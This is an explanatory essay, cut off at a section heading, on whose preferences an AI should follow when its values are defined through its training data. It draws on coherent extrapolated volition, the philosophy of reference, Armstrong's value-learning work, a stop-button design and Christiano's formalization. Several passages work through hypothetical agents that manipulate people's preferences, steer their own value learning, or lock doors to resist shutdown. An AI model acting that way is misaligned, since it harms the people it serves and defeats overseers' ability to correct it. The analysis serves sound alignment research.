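# Actual or hypothetical authors: whose preferences an AI should follow when its values are defined through its training data

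## What has to be decided when an AI's values are defined by reference to people

Indirect specification means giving an AI a goal by referring to people instead of describing the goal. The developers pick out certain people, and the AI has to find out what those people want, or would decide, and act on that. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, usually call this approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of a goal that depends on what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

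Today's AI systems learn largely from text, answers and ratings that people produced, so the obvious people to refer to are whoever produced that material. That could mean the people who actually wrote the data, or hypothetical people, such as the author whom a statistical model infers from the text, or the authors there would have been if history had gone differently. The choice between these has no standard treatment and no named camps. Relevant arguments appear in proposals for very powerful AI, in the philosophy of reference and in decision theory.

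### Why refer to people at all

The main reason to define an AI's values by reference to people is that nobody can write a complete list of what people want. The web essay *value is complex and fragile* describes a man who asks for a cheap local bicycle that fits an adult male and receives a list of adult bicycles in Oxford that need repair. Nothing in his request ruled them out. A cake recipe for a reader without common sense would have to forbid squid, gamma radiation, Toyotas and endless other things. People seldom need such warnings from one another because they share an evolved psychology, which a machine may not share.

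Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, put the same point in rough mathematics. Suppose that what people care about is a sum of many components,

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x),

where x is a way the future might go. (The number is only an illustration; he thought that human psychology has hundreds of drives, and he added that it does not really run on utility functions.) A programmer who writes ten commandments supplies at best V₁ to V₁₀, rough copies of the first ten components. The copies will differ from the originals in places, which is bad enough. Worse, U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ are missing altogether, and a powerful AI would sacrifice all of them for a small gain in the ten it has. It might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty.

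*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* sorts genies into those to whom one can safely say "do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, and those too weak or stupid to matter. The safe wish specifies a goal indirectly, because the genie has to work out from the person what the goal is. A later note clarifies that the essay is about how much information a goal must contain to match human values. It does not imply that a very intelligent machine would fail to predict those values, though that misreading has become more tempting as AI systems have improved. A system might predict them well and still pursue something else, so its developers still have to make "what these people want" the goal.

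Defining an AI's values by reference to people also allows for the possibility that their current values are mistaken. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. If they had told it to find out what they would want after learning more, their descendants might have fared better.

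People who disagree about what is good might still accept a common procedure for consulting people. Arbital gives the example of two physicists who dispute the mass of the electron. Neither would want a machine built with the other's figure or a compromise figure, but both could accept one that weighs the evidence by sound rules. A shared procedure only partly resolves a disagreement about values, since the disagreement can become one about whom to consult. A commenter on Arbital's page lists some candidates: every living person equally, every creature whose wishes one could plausibly work out, people in proportion to their present influence, every human who ever lived, and the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these stands out enough to end the argument.

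### Whom the words pick out

The authors are the people whose writing, answers or judgements make up the training data. They get confused with the developers, the people or organisation that build and train the AI. The two groups can overlap, but for a large language model most authors have no connection to the developers, and many are dead.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions. They wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". The labelers, who were paid to write and rate answers, are authors, while the researchers are developers. The people who wrote the web pages and books from which GPT-3 first learned are also authors, but the quotation doesn't mention them. An instruction to follow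 "the people who made you" could mean any of these three groups.

Once it is clear which group is meant, a definition can refer to it indexically or subjunctively. Indexical reference depends on the speaker's own place in the actual world. "My landlord" picks out a particular person because of where the speaker lives, and "the people who made the data I learned from" picks out particular people because of the AI's actual history. To find them, the AI would trace what caused the data, such as who typed this or clicked on that. Subjunctive reference picks out whoever would fit a description under some supposition, as in "whoever would be my landlord if the sale had gone through." If the buyer was to be a company that nobody ever founded, that phrase refers to nothing that exists. An AI told to follow "whoever would have written this data under such-and-such conditions" may be in the same position,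 in which case it could reason about these people but could not ask them anything.

### Hypothetical people and hypothetical circumstances

Every indirect specification has a base, the set of people it refers to, and conditions, the circumstances in which the AI reads off their preferences. Either can be real or imagined, independently of the other. Most serious proposals are phrased in terms of what people *would* want, but some of these concern real people, because "would" can mean that the people are hypothetical, that the conditions are, or both.

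Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, shows why the two need separating. It starts from a case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Fred would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls this the choice of Fred's volition, as opposed to his decision. The helper who works this out imagines a change in what Fred knows, but is still imagining Fred.

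The full proposal does this for all of humankind. The AI models living people, works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together, and then looks for wishes that agree. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as on numbers. In Yudkowsky's sketch, a strong, clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might block a weak, muddled one among 60 percent. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI leaves the matter open. If they diverge on everything, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky meant the result as a starting point, a way to ask humanity what sort of system it wants, and he warned that his views on the details were changing as he wrote. According to Arbital, the scheme is far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI.

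In Arbital's summary, the AI does what *currently existing* humans would want under counterfactual conditions, so only the conditions are hypothetical.

Yudkowsky also considered a hypothetical base as a fallback. If humanity's own volition turned out badly, the programmers might extrapolate from "an idealized generic human" or from an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice individuals. He was wary of this because developers who can keep trying bases until they like the result are choosing the result themselves. He proposed to allow them about three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three).

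The remaining combination, hypothetical people in ordinary circumstances, is already in use. Smart and colleagues found studies in which simulated humans stand in for real people. A simulation that judges a model's answers as a paid rater would is a hypothetical person doing an ordinary job.

| | Actual conditions | Hypothetical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual people** | Paid raters, whose recorded choices train a model to follow instructions | Coherent extrapolated volition: living humans, as they would choose with more knowledge and reflection |
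| **Hypothetical people** | A simulated rater, who judges a model's answers in place of a person | Yudkowsky's fallback: an imaginary civilisation of nice people, whose wishes the AI extrapolates |

The EA Forum's entry gives the example of a rational agent under idealised conditions, who, like the imaginary civilisation, is no particular person. So "indirect normativity" covers proposals that consult only hypothetical agents as well as those that consult real people.

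The base and the conditions become harder to separate when the conditions are extreme. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and supposes that someone wants his opinion on how to program one. Fred would need years of education, and today's Fred might not recognise the man he became. Yudkowsky measures this change by what he calls distance. Fred would readily agree with an extrapolated wish at a short distance once he heard it, but would find one at a long distance incomprehensible. A developer who insists on actual people and then idealises them that far preserves little of who they are. Even so, extrapolation from an actual base starts with a real person and must, in Yudkowsky's words, "climb the mountain of your volition from the foothills of your current self". With a hypothetical base, it starts from a description that somebody wrote.

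Deciding whose minds to include in the base is a moral choice. Tomasik, in *CEV*, calls the set of minds in Yudkowsky's scheme arbitrary and asks why it leaves out animals, the dead, and humans who might have been born but were not. He also objects to the conditions, because even after the developers have picked the minds, they still have astronomically many ways to extrapolate them. He later warmed to the spirit of the proposal but stayed apprehensive about its results. A reader replied that even an incomplete definition rules out most possible value systems.

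Arbital defends using "all existing humans" as the base on the grounds that anyone left out can get in through the conditions. If people who had thought it over would want animals or the dead to count, the AI will count them, whereas a mistaken inclusion in the base is hard to undo. But Arbital concedes that the same reasoning would let the developers consult only themselves and trust their own better judgement to bring in everyone else. It argues against this on grounds of fairness and politics, because living people are affected and can object, whereas the dead physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". This is a reason to pick a base on which people can agree, but it does not establish that the dead, or merely possible people, have no claim.

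### If octopuses had written the corpus

In a hypothetical history, octopuses instead of humans become intelligent, build computers and write the corpus from which an AI learns. Developers in both that history and ours tell their AI to follow the authors' values. Each AI then has to decide what to do with a low coastal plain. In this example, human authors want the plain dry for houses and fields, while octopus authors want it under water.

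On the indexical reading, "the authors" means *my* authors, so it refers to different authors for different AIs, just as "here" refers to different places depending on where it is said. The AI in our history therefore keeps the plain dry and the AI in the octopuses' history floods it, even though the same words define their values. Our AI gives no weight to octopus preferences, because no octopus wrote any of its data.

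On the subjunctive reading, whose preferences the AI follows depends almost entirely on how the supposition is stated. One version is "whoever would have written the corpus if some species on Earth had learned to build computers". That description covers humans, octopuses and perhaps crows equally in both histories, so the two AIs have the same goal. They need weights for the candidates, and neither humans nor octopuses get everything they want. Another version is "whoever would most probably have written exactly this text". A corpus full of knees and kitchens then points to humans, one full of suckers and dens points to octopuses, and the result matches the indexical reading almost exactly. Nobody would deliberately choose "whoever would have written the corpus if octopuses had become intelligent", but under that wording our own AI floods the plain.

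(There is also rigid reference, which keeps the same people whatever other situation one considers.)

Changing the conditions has a different effect. Suppose our AI follows its actual human authors as they would be if they understood octopus minds thoroughly. Some of them might then want to leave stretches of coast to the octopuses, and the AI would do so. The octopuses would still have no vote, so they would benefit only if humans came to care about them.

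### Where the readings come apart

For most requests, it makes no difference whether an AI follows the preferences of its actual authors or those of any plausible hypothetical ones. Someone who wants a letter translated, for example, will get the same translation either way. The two readings lead to different responses in a few identifiable circumstances.

The actual author and the one a model infers can differ when several explanations fit the data. Ten thousand ratings in favour of polite answers could come from a rater who values courtesy, or from a hurried rater who judged by tone and never checked the facts. If the AI must follow the actual raters, one explanation is correct, and somebody could ask them which. If it must follow the inferred author, the inference determines who that author is, so a bad rule for choosing between explanations gives the AI bad preferences to follow. Paul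 Christiano's 2012 proposal has this problem because it constructs a hypothetical person from recorded data. Smart and colleagues cite a stronger version from Marcus Arvan, who argued in 2024 that finite observations always leave infinitely many "misaligned" functions open, and concluded that alignment is impossible. His premise is enough to show that the inferred author may differ from the real one, but it doesn't show that alignment is impossible, because the number of rival functions doesn't determine how probable each one is.

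If an AI is meant to follow its actual authors, developers also have to decide which moment's preferences count, because people can change their minds after the corpus is collected. An author inferred from the text keeps the views the text shows. For real authors, both the present and the far future are uncomfortable choices. Yudkowsky observes that Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from much of the America of 2000, including things we count as progress. Arbital notes that an AI cannot simply predict what people will think in a thousand years and act on that, because its own actions would help to shape what they think.

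There are also questions that the authors never answered. Some answers follow from what a person is already like. Fred does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, yet he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips. For harder questions, he would have to learn a great deal first. If he is alive, someone can teach him and then ask, but the teaching changes him, and Yudkowsky expected that Freds in different possible futures would give different answers. If a person exists only in a model, the only answer is what the model produces, and there is no real person to check it with.

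The last circumstance is how the AI makes decisions. An ordinary agent that reads a human corpus concludes that humans wrote it and stops considering octopus authors. An updateless agent chooses one overall policy using its starting probabilities and still counts possible worlds that its evidence later rules out, so the octopuses may still matter to it.

### How often researchers say whose values they mean

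Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and report that 91 percent did not specify which group of humans the AI should take its values from. This report calls that group the base.

They began with four much-cited papers on training language models and other systems from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, sorted these by citation count, and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two annotators read each remaining paper and answered a fixed list of questions. They agreed about 85 percent of the time overall. They agreed 80 percent of the time on whether a paper states which humans' values it means, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.30 for that question. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same, as they were here, so this is less of a problem than it looks, but the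 91 percent is still only approximate. The sample also overrepresents one way of training AI and includes nothing after 2024.

It is sometimes defensible for a paper not to specify whose preferences to follow, because it may offer a method and leave that choice to whoever uses it. Smart and colleagues quote Leike and colleagues, who claimed in 2018 that their approach was agnostic about the ethical paradigm and the user's preferences, so long as somebody supplied enough feedback. That is a fair description of a method, but in any actual experiment somebody supplied the feedback, and only 29 of the 94 papers reported the number of raters. The number was usually below a hundred, with one exception of 13,000.

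Smart and colleagues also describe a drift towards "alignment without humans", in which researchers who find human raters too costly, slow or unreliable use other models' judgements instead. A team that replaces its raters with simulated ones has moved from actual people to hypothetical people, even if no one on the team saw this as a decision about whose values count.

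## Fixing the reference to people as they are, or letting it vary

If the human authors wanted the coastal plain dry but something makes them want it under water, "what the authors want" could mean the old wish or the new one. In the 1970s, philosophers of language worked out how words keep or change their reference in such cases. AI researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to design agents that learn values from people.

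### Names, "now" and "actually"

In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke called a term a rigid designator if it refers to the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. "Nixon" is a rigid designator, but "the US President in 1970" is not, because someone else could have won the election. "The authors" is also non-rigid, because in another possible world octopuses could have written the training corpus. Developers could replace it with a list of names, which would refer to the same people no matter who had written the corpus.

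A list of names doesn't fix what those people want. The name "Ana" is rigid, but "what Ana wants" is not, since she might have wanted something else. Kripke's discussion of the standard metre suggests how to fix her preference too. Someone stipulates that a metre is the length of a certain stick at a time t₀. The stick only picks out a length, so if somebody had heated it at t₀, it would have been longer than a metre. Developers could likewise use Ana's state of mind at t₀ to pick out a preference, which the AI would keep following even if Ana lost it.

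In *Demonstratives* (written in 1977), David Kaplan distinguished two kinds of meaning that words like "I" and "now" have. An expression's character is the rule that determines what it refers to in a given context. Its content is what it contributes on a particular occasion of use. When Ana and Ben both say "I am cold now", their sentences share a character, but one content is about Ana and the other about Ben.

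An AI could store "what my authors want now" as a fixed answer or as a rule. If it works out on Monday what they want and stores the answer, it will serve Monday's wishes permanently. If it stores the rule and applies it again each morning, it will serve their new wishes when they change. The two designs conflict, because an AI that on Monday cares only about Monday's wishes has a reason to stop itself from applying the rule again.

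Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone, in *Two Notions of Necessity* (1980), studied the word "actually". In "Ana might have been taller than she actually is", the word takes the listener back from the imagined world to the real one. "What the authors actually want" therefore refers to their real wishes even in a sentence about some other possibility. But one can also ask what the phrase would have referred to if the other possibility had been the real one. Each answer depends on which world counts as actual and on which world is under discussion, which is why philosophers call this kind of theory two-dimensional. Take a pill that makes everyone want the plain flooded. "What the authors actually want" then refers to the following:

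| | Talking about the world without the pill | Talking about the world with the pill |
|---|---|---|
| **The world without the pill is actual** | A dry plain | A dry plain |
| **The world with the pill is actual** | A flooded plain | A flooded plain |

Without "actually", both rows would read "a dry plain, a flooded plain", because the phrase would simply follow whichever world was under discussion.

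### Lewis's "we" and the pill

The same choice arises in Lewis's theory of what it is for something to be good. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that conditions are ideal when a person is imaginatively acquainted with the thing. How many people "we" covers depends on how widely they share the relevant dispositions, so at the extreme, someone who talks about what is valuable may speak only for himself.

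On this account, a pill changes nothing if it only produces a craving, like that of a smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke, because it would not change people's second-order desires. It also changes nothing if it works by making people forget what a flood is like, because better acquaintance would undo the effect. So suppose that the pill changes what people desire to desire, and that no amount of vivid imagining reverses the change.

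If "we" means people as they are in whatever situation is under discussion, then flooding the plain would be good in a world where everyone had taken the pill. Most people find that hard to accept and would say that the pill makes people want something bad. If "we" means us as we actually are, they can say so, because the standard is still our present dispositions. Lewis denies that his theory would count different things as values whenever our dispositions were different, but he admits that it comes "too close for comfort".

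The discomfort arises because, as the table shows, people who had taken the pill could also define value by what "we" are actually disposed to value. They would be referring to their own dispositions, so they would be right, in their sense, to call the flood good. Adding "actually" lets us keep our verdict but gives no reason to prefer our dispositions to theirs. Lewis considered this repair and thought it made the worry harder to express but did not remove it.

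The repair is more useful to an AI developer, though, than to a moral philosopher. Developers who write the definition before anyone takes the pill need the AI not to treat the pill as a way of doing its job, and they can achieve that by fixing the definition to present dispositions, without proving the later people wrong. But this doesn't protect against whatever shaped those dispositions beforehand. If the developers and authors had taken the pill the previous week, the same definition would require the AI to flood the plain.

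### Morality as a fixed computation

Yudkowsky reaches the same verdict on the pill by a different argument. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, he holds that words like "fair" and "right" refer to a logical function, as "product" refers to multiplication. In his example, three people find a pie that belongs to nobody, and one of them, Zaire, wants all of it. A third each is fair, however Zaire would like to define the word. Altering someone's brain wouldn't change what is right either. If someone rewired Yudkowsky so that proofs full of vowels gave him the feeling he now gets from elegant ones, the feeling would be about vowels, and those proofs would be no more elegant than before. By the same reasoning, people who have taken the pill have started computing a different function rather than formed a new opinion about what is right.

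Some philosophers have told him that this is rigid designation. He declines the label because he cares about the function itself, not which word refers to it.

One objection to fixing the function is that any mistakes in it become permanent. His account of how people come to disagree about fairness partly answers this. They may reason badly from shared principles, or they may have the facts wrong, for instance if they think that there are two pies or that Zaire has no feelings. Both errors can still be corrected under a fixed function, because it fixes the standard and not anyone's current answers. But people may also use the word "fairness" for different functions, in which case he thinks they simply want different things.

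That leaves a serious gap. A slaveholder who believed that slaves hardly suffered was wrong about a fact. One who knew how much they suffered and gave it no weight would, on this view, be computing something other than rightness, and no amount of checking by his own standard would show him a mistake. An AI that he had tied to that standard would have kept it. We can say that he was wrong by our standard, but we can't rule out that our own function has a similar hole in it. (A commenter adds that human moral intuitions may differ too widely for there to be a single function that "we" share.)

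Developers can't write the function down, so they have to refer to the people whose minds contain it. Those minds change, so developers still have to choose which point in time they mean.

### Two ways to score the same future

Let w be a way the future might go, and let S(w, P) measure, from 0 to 1, how well w satisfies preferences P. The developers could score the AI in either of these ways:

U_eval(w) = S(w, P_T(w))

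U_fix(w) = S(w, P_t₀)

P_T(w) stands for the preferences people have in w at the later evaluation time T, and P_t₀ stands for the preferences they had at the fixed time t₀. The preferences depend on w, and therefore on what the AI does, only in U_eval.

Suppose the sea is rising. People want the plain dry (X), but the best wall the AI can build has only a 0.2 probability of holding. The AI could instead alter people so that they want the plain flooded (Y), which is certain to happen if it does nothing about the sea. Under U_eval, building the wall scores 0.2 and altering people scores 1.0. Under U_fix, building the wall still scores 0.2, but altering people and letting the sea in scores 0, because at t₀ they wanted the plain dry. If the AI alters them and builds the wall anyway, it still scores only 0.2, so it gains nothing by altering them.

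Philosophers of well-being know the U_eval result from cases about a single person. In *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World*, Faith can become an astronaut, or she can take a pill and become a pilot, content with that life. If getting what she wants while she still wants it is what's good for a person, both futures are equally good for Faith. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a harsher case from Richard Arneson. A man who loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking could take a pill that leaves him wanting only to read about science. He would abandon all of them and be happier. People who find that offer repellent have a reason to reject U_eval, although they may object only to losing particular attachments, and not to changes of preference in general.

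U_fix doesn't remove every reason to interfere with people. Suppose the townspeople change their minds on their own and vote to stop paying for the wall, which halves its chance of holding. An AI that maximises U_fix now scores 0.1 if it respects the vote and 0.2 if it manipulates people back to their old opinion. Although it has no use for new preferences, it may have a strong reason to preserve old ones. Only a wish that people already had at t₀, such as a wish not to be manipulated, would count against the manipulation.

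### How an agent can steer what it learns

An AI that learns its values by asking people can influence what it learns, because it can often predict their answers. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, examines an agent that is unsure which of several utility functions is correct and weights each by its probability of being correct. Such an agent might engage in what Armstrong calls motivated value selection, for example by asking its questions when people are tired or phrasing them to get the answer that suits it.

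His example borrows a joke from the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that baking cakes is good and a 50% chance that killing people is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which view is right before it acts. Each cake or death is worth one unit on the view that favours it. If the agent doesn't ask, it will choose the deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

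A naive agent rates everything by its present, divided values. If it asks, half the time it will hear "cake" and bake one, which it now rates at 0.5, and half the time it will hear "death" and cause three, which it now rates at 1.5. The average is 1, so it prefers not to ask. Its error is to judge its future acts by values it will no longer hold. Armstrong's correction is to weight each utility function u by P(C(u)|w), the probability that u is correct given the world w that results:

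choose the action a that maximises Σ_w P(w|e, a) Σ_u u(w) P(C(u)|w)

where e is the agent's evidence so far. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks.

The agent may also know in advance that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't, its values stay evenly divided and it expects 1.5 from the deaths, so even the corrected agent avoids asking. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, it would scheme to get somebody to say "cake". Armstrong therefore adds a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics, which says that no action may change the agent's expected probability that any u is correct. A parallel rule for ordinary evidence is that someone who knows tomorrow's evidence will convince them should be convinced today.

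The condition is still too weak. Suppose the agent will find out which option is easy (three units) and which is hard (one unit), and that a reliable source would tell it that the moral option is the hard one. Nothing here favours cake over death, so the condition holds. Yet an agent that listens will end up with one unit, and one that refuses to listen expects 1.5. Armstrong's final version requires the balance to hold given any fact h:

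E(P(C(u)|h, a)) = P(C(u)|h), for every u, a and h.

He concedes that he doesn't know how to design an agent that satisfies this condition, and that it may be too strong to be useful.

Fixing the time removes much of the difficulty. In the cake example, what counts as correct depends on what somebody tells the agent, so the agent can leave this undecided by not asking. If "correct" meant what the programmers already believed at t₀, an agent that could predict the answer "cake" would already know that cake was right. A reader of Armstrong's web post *Proper value learning through indifference* made a similar point, that learning values should be like learning any other fact. The reply was that this works only if the AI can't affect whatever defines its utility function. An AI can affect an input field in which programmers type, but according to the reply, such a field is a much easier way to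 define an early AI's utility function.

### Paying an agent to accept new values

Armstrong's other approach drops the probabilities and lets a signal change the agent's utility function, with the agent neither seeking nor resisting the change. *Proper value learning through indifference* introduces it with a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. A friend wants the £10 to go to Oxfam. If the friend gives £9 to the malaria charity, the donor can switch and lose nothing, because the donor values £10 to Oxfam as much as the missing £1. Developers can compensate an AI in the same way, with utility instead of money.

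Let the agent currently maximise u, plus a constant C left over from earlier changes. A signal tells it to switch to v. The signal passes through a random process that almost always lets it through but has a minute chance of blocking it for good, so that both outcomes have a well-defined expectation. Write u→v for a switch and u→u for a blocked one. On switching, the agent's overall utility changes from u + C to

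v − E(v|u→v) + E(u|u→u) + C.

The subtracted term is the value the agent can expect by its new standard, and the added term is the value it would have expected by its old one.

In the example of the plain, let u be the utility for keeping it dry and v the utility for flooding it, and let the signal be a change in what people want. If the AI alters people and switches, it expects 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.2, the same as if nothing changes. Armstrong proves that, in general, the agent acts purely on u before the switch and purely on v afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. It also gains nothing by making v easier to satisfy in advance, since the subtracted term rises by the same amount. The utilities must be bounded, or at least the agent must be able to produce only bounded amounts of them.

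This makes the agent behave strangely in some ways. Suppose it knows that its values will switch next week, and it can raise the wall's chance of holding by 0.1 today or, with better stone, by 0.2 next month. It plans as though its values would never switch, so it waits for the stone, and by next month it no longer wants a wall. It will also give up any amount of what it is going to value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. Armstrong thinks indifference requires this, though it is perhaps undesirable. He also cites Soares and colleagues, who pointed out that such an agent may let the machinery for updating its values decay, or build other agents that lack it.

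Indifference also leaves people unprotected, because the AI has no motive either to alter them or to avoid altering them as a side effect of something useful. A commenter on the web post objected that the AI would let a saboteur rewrite its values. Armstrong replied that it accepts only changes made through a specified route, such as certain conversations with certain people, and resists all others. Whoever specifies the route therefore has to get it right, and Armstrong himself says that an agent with a stupid criterion for changing its values will change them in a stupid way.

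### Setting people's values by intervention

Developers could score the AI on the assumption that it can't change anyone else's values, instead of compensating it for a change in its own. *Stop button*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to switching an AI off. The AI evaluates each policy under two suppositions. In one, a person tries to press the button, and the policy earns credit if the AI stops. In the other, nobody tries, and the policy earns credit for the AI's ordinary task. A simulation imposes each supposition and maintains it whatever the AI does, so the AI gains nothing by scaring people into pressing the button or charming them out of it. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, by the same author, generalises the idea by rewarding the AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens, instead of for the outcome.

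For values in general, the author sketched this formula:

U = E_{v∼A}[v | do(H = v)]

H is the variable for human preferences in the AI's causal model of the world. A is a probability distribution over preferences people might have. The notation do(H = v), from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means setting H to v and cutting it off from its usual causes. The developers draw a v from A, simulate a world in which people want v, score the AI by v, and average the scores over many draws.

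Suppose A gives equal odds to people wanting the plain dry and wanting it flooded. An AI that always floods the plain scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Trying to alter people first doesn't help, because the simulation holds their wishes fixed. An AI that finds out what people want and then does its best to provide it scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, so the AI has an incentive to observe people. Unlike U_fix, this design also makes the AI follow people when they change their minds, because it has learned to act on whatever wishes it finds.

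How much this helps depends on A. If A puts 99 percent of its weight on a flooded plain, always flooding scores 0.99 and asking first scores 0.992, so even a small penalty for asking would lead the AI to flood the plain without asking. Somebody has to choose A, and that choice determines how hard the AI will try to serve people with unusual wishes.

The author was also unsure whether anyone can infer human values from behaviour, or whether people have values in the required sense at all, and was more comfortable applying the method to a simple act such as reaching for a button. Applying it to preferences in general would also require an enormous number of suppositions, most of them far from anything that happens. Situations like the real one might then carry so little weight in the average that the AI never learns to behave well in them.

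A critic who commented on *Stop button* worried that an AI might learn to tell people's real wishes from imposed ones and care only about the imposed ones. In the critic's scenario, the AI does something horrifying and locks the doors when people rush to shut it down, because its own behaviour caused their wish to stop it. The author replied that training would include runs in which the AI builds its locked room and the simulation then makes people want to stop it, so it would learn not to lock the doors. The critic answered that a capable system might notice that no intervention was under way, a situation it had never met in training, and that its training scores wouldn't guarantee anything about what it did then. The reply shows that the intended policy leaves the doors open, but a formula can't settle the critic's doubt about whether training would produce that policy.

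The post itself lists further problems. The AI may build elaborate systems to monitor what people want, and it has no reason to make sure other machines it has set to work will stop when it does. Because it ignores its own influence on whether people want to stop it, it has no reason to avoid upsetting them unless doing so is part of its ordinary task.

### When people change their minds for good reasons

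U_fix works well against the pill because it ignores every later change in people's values, including changes they would defend. Some of these changes are only apparent. In the discussion of *Proper value learning through indifference*, one reader remarks that many eighteen-year-olds expect to have different values at eighty and don't mind. Another replies that someone who grows more conservative with age may want the same basic things but have more money and a family to protect. U_fix can handle such cases if P_t₀ contains people's basic aims. For example, townspeople might want a dry plain because they think it safe, then learn that the wall will collapse onto their houses. They still want safety and have learned a fact about how to get it. But if they come to care about the birds in the salt marsh, which they didn't care about at t₀, an AI that maximises U_fix will still drain the marsh.

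In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable, and in the next part of her series she discusses which changes of value are legitimate. A reader suggested polling people at various ages to settle whether values change. Polls could show that a town had come to love its marsh, but they couldn't show whether a good documentary or a manipulative AI had caused the change, which a designer needs to know.

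One reply is that people at t₀ have wishes about their own future wishes. Most would probably want an AI to take account of what they come to care about through experience and argument, but not what somebody drugs them into wanting. If P_t₀ includes those wishes, then under U_fix the AI already follows some changes and ignores others. This seems to be the best defence of fixing the time, but the result is only as good as the wishes people had at t₀. Someone who feared then that he might lose his faith could want the AI to ignore his later wishes if he did lose it, even through careful thought.

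Smith (1989), in the symposium where Lewis first presented his theory, offers a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's dispositions at a particular time. An act is right if a person would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One such principle might be that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is at least somewhat desirable. A slaveholder who gave no weight to pain would then be making a mistake, and an AI could follow the changes of mind that such principles support. Smith concedes that if no such principles are valid, every claim that something is right is strictly false, unless we revise what we mean by "right". Developers who used his standard would also have to find these principles, and referring to people was supposed to spare them much of that work.

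A more modest approach is to move t₀ forward at intervals. Between reviews, the AI serves the preferences people had at the last review. At each review it adopts their current preferences under Armstrong's compensation rule, so that it gains nothing by influencing the result. The preferences it serves may be out of date between reviews, though for less time than under a single t₀. The reviews still need to be protected from anyone else who wants to influence them, and from side effects of the AI's work.

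Regular reviews also let the AI keep asking living people about the preferences it should follow. With a single t₀, Ana can tell the AI what she wants today, but after twenty years she may misremember her old wishes or describe them in light of her new ones. The AI would then have to infer her wishes at t₀ largely from what she wrote and did at the time.

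## Defining a hypothetical author from recorded data

If developers have to infer what Ana wants from what she wrote and did, they could let the inference itself define whom the AI follows. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) describes a goal of this kind. As far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI, and he warned readers against running an AI on it, but he hoped that a precise proposal would at least attract precise objections.

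### The procedure

The developers choose a person, say Ana, and record what she perceives and how she responds. They define a human model as the simplest program that would have given the same responses to the same inputs. They then imagine this model in a favourable environment, with a virtual terminal, a computer far more powerful than any real one, and as much time as it needs to work out what is good. Whatever it finally enters at the terminal defines the AI's utility. In symbols:

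D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}

M* = the shortest program M for which M(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i

U = the output of E(M*)

D is the record, and each xᵢ stands for everything Ana had perceived up to her response yᵢ. E is a program that describes the imagined environment and runs M* inside it.

The person in this definition is M*. Ana supplied the record, and if all goes well M* thinks as she does, but the AI follows M* wherever they differ. So both the base and the conditions are hypothetical. If the developers used a corpus written by many people instead of Ana's record, M* would be an imagined author of that corpus.

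Christiano later called the second half of the procedure "explicit" extrapolation, because it imagines a person in good circumstances and treats whatever she does there as what she would decide. He thought this half was probably more important, and that other ways of modelling the person had mostly replaced the first half.

He imagined so much time because philosophers have not settled what is good, and developers who fear a catastrophe can't wait for them. The developers can instead leave the philosophy to someone who has more time. One critic found it superficial to hand the problem to nonexistent people on nonexistent hardware, and compared it to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon to study global warming. He thought that living researchers should work out the answer themselves. M* has more resources than they do, so handing over the problem is worthwhile only if they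 would otherwise run out of time or computing power.

The process can output a single number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. If M* instead had to output a complete utility function, a rule that scores every possible future, the developers would have to decide in advance what counts as a "possible future". Although mathematics fixes the output of a program, the number can still depend on what the AI does, because M* can write a program that simulates the world with the AI in it and scores the result. Similarly, a pupil who decides to answer "seven" to everything settles the result of any calculation that includes a correct prediction of her answer. In a later discussion, Christiano imagined M* producing a function from the AI's actions to numbers between 0 and 1, which also leaves the choice of format to M*.

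### Why the AI need not run the process

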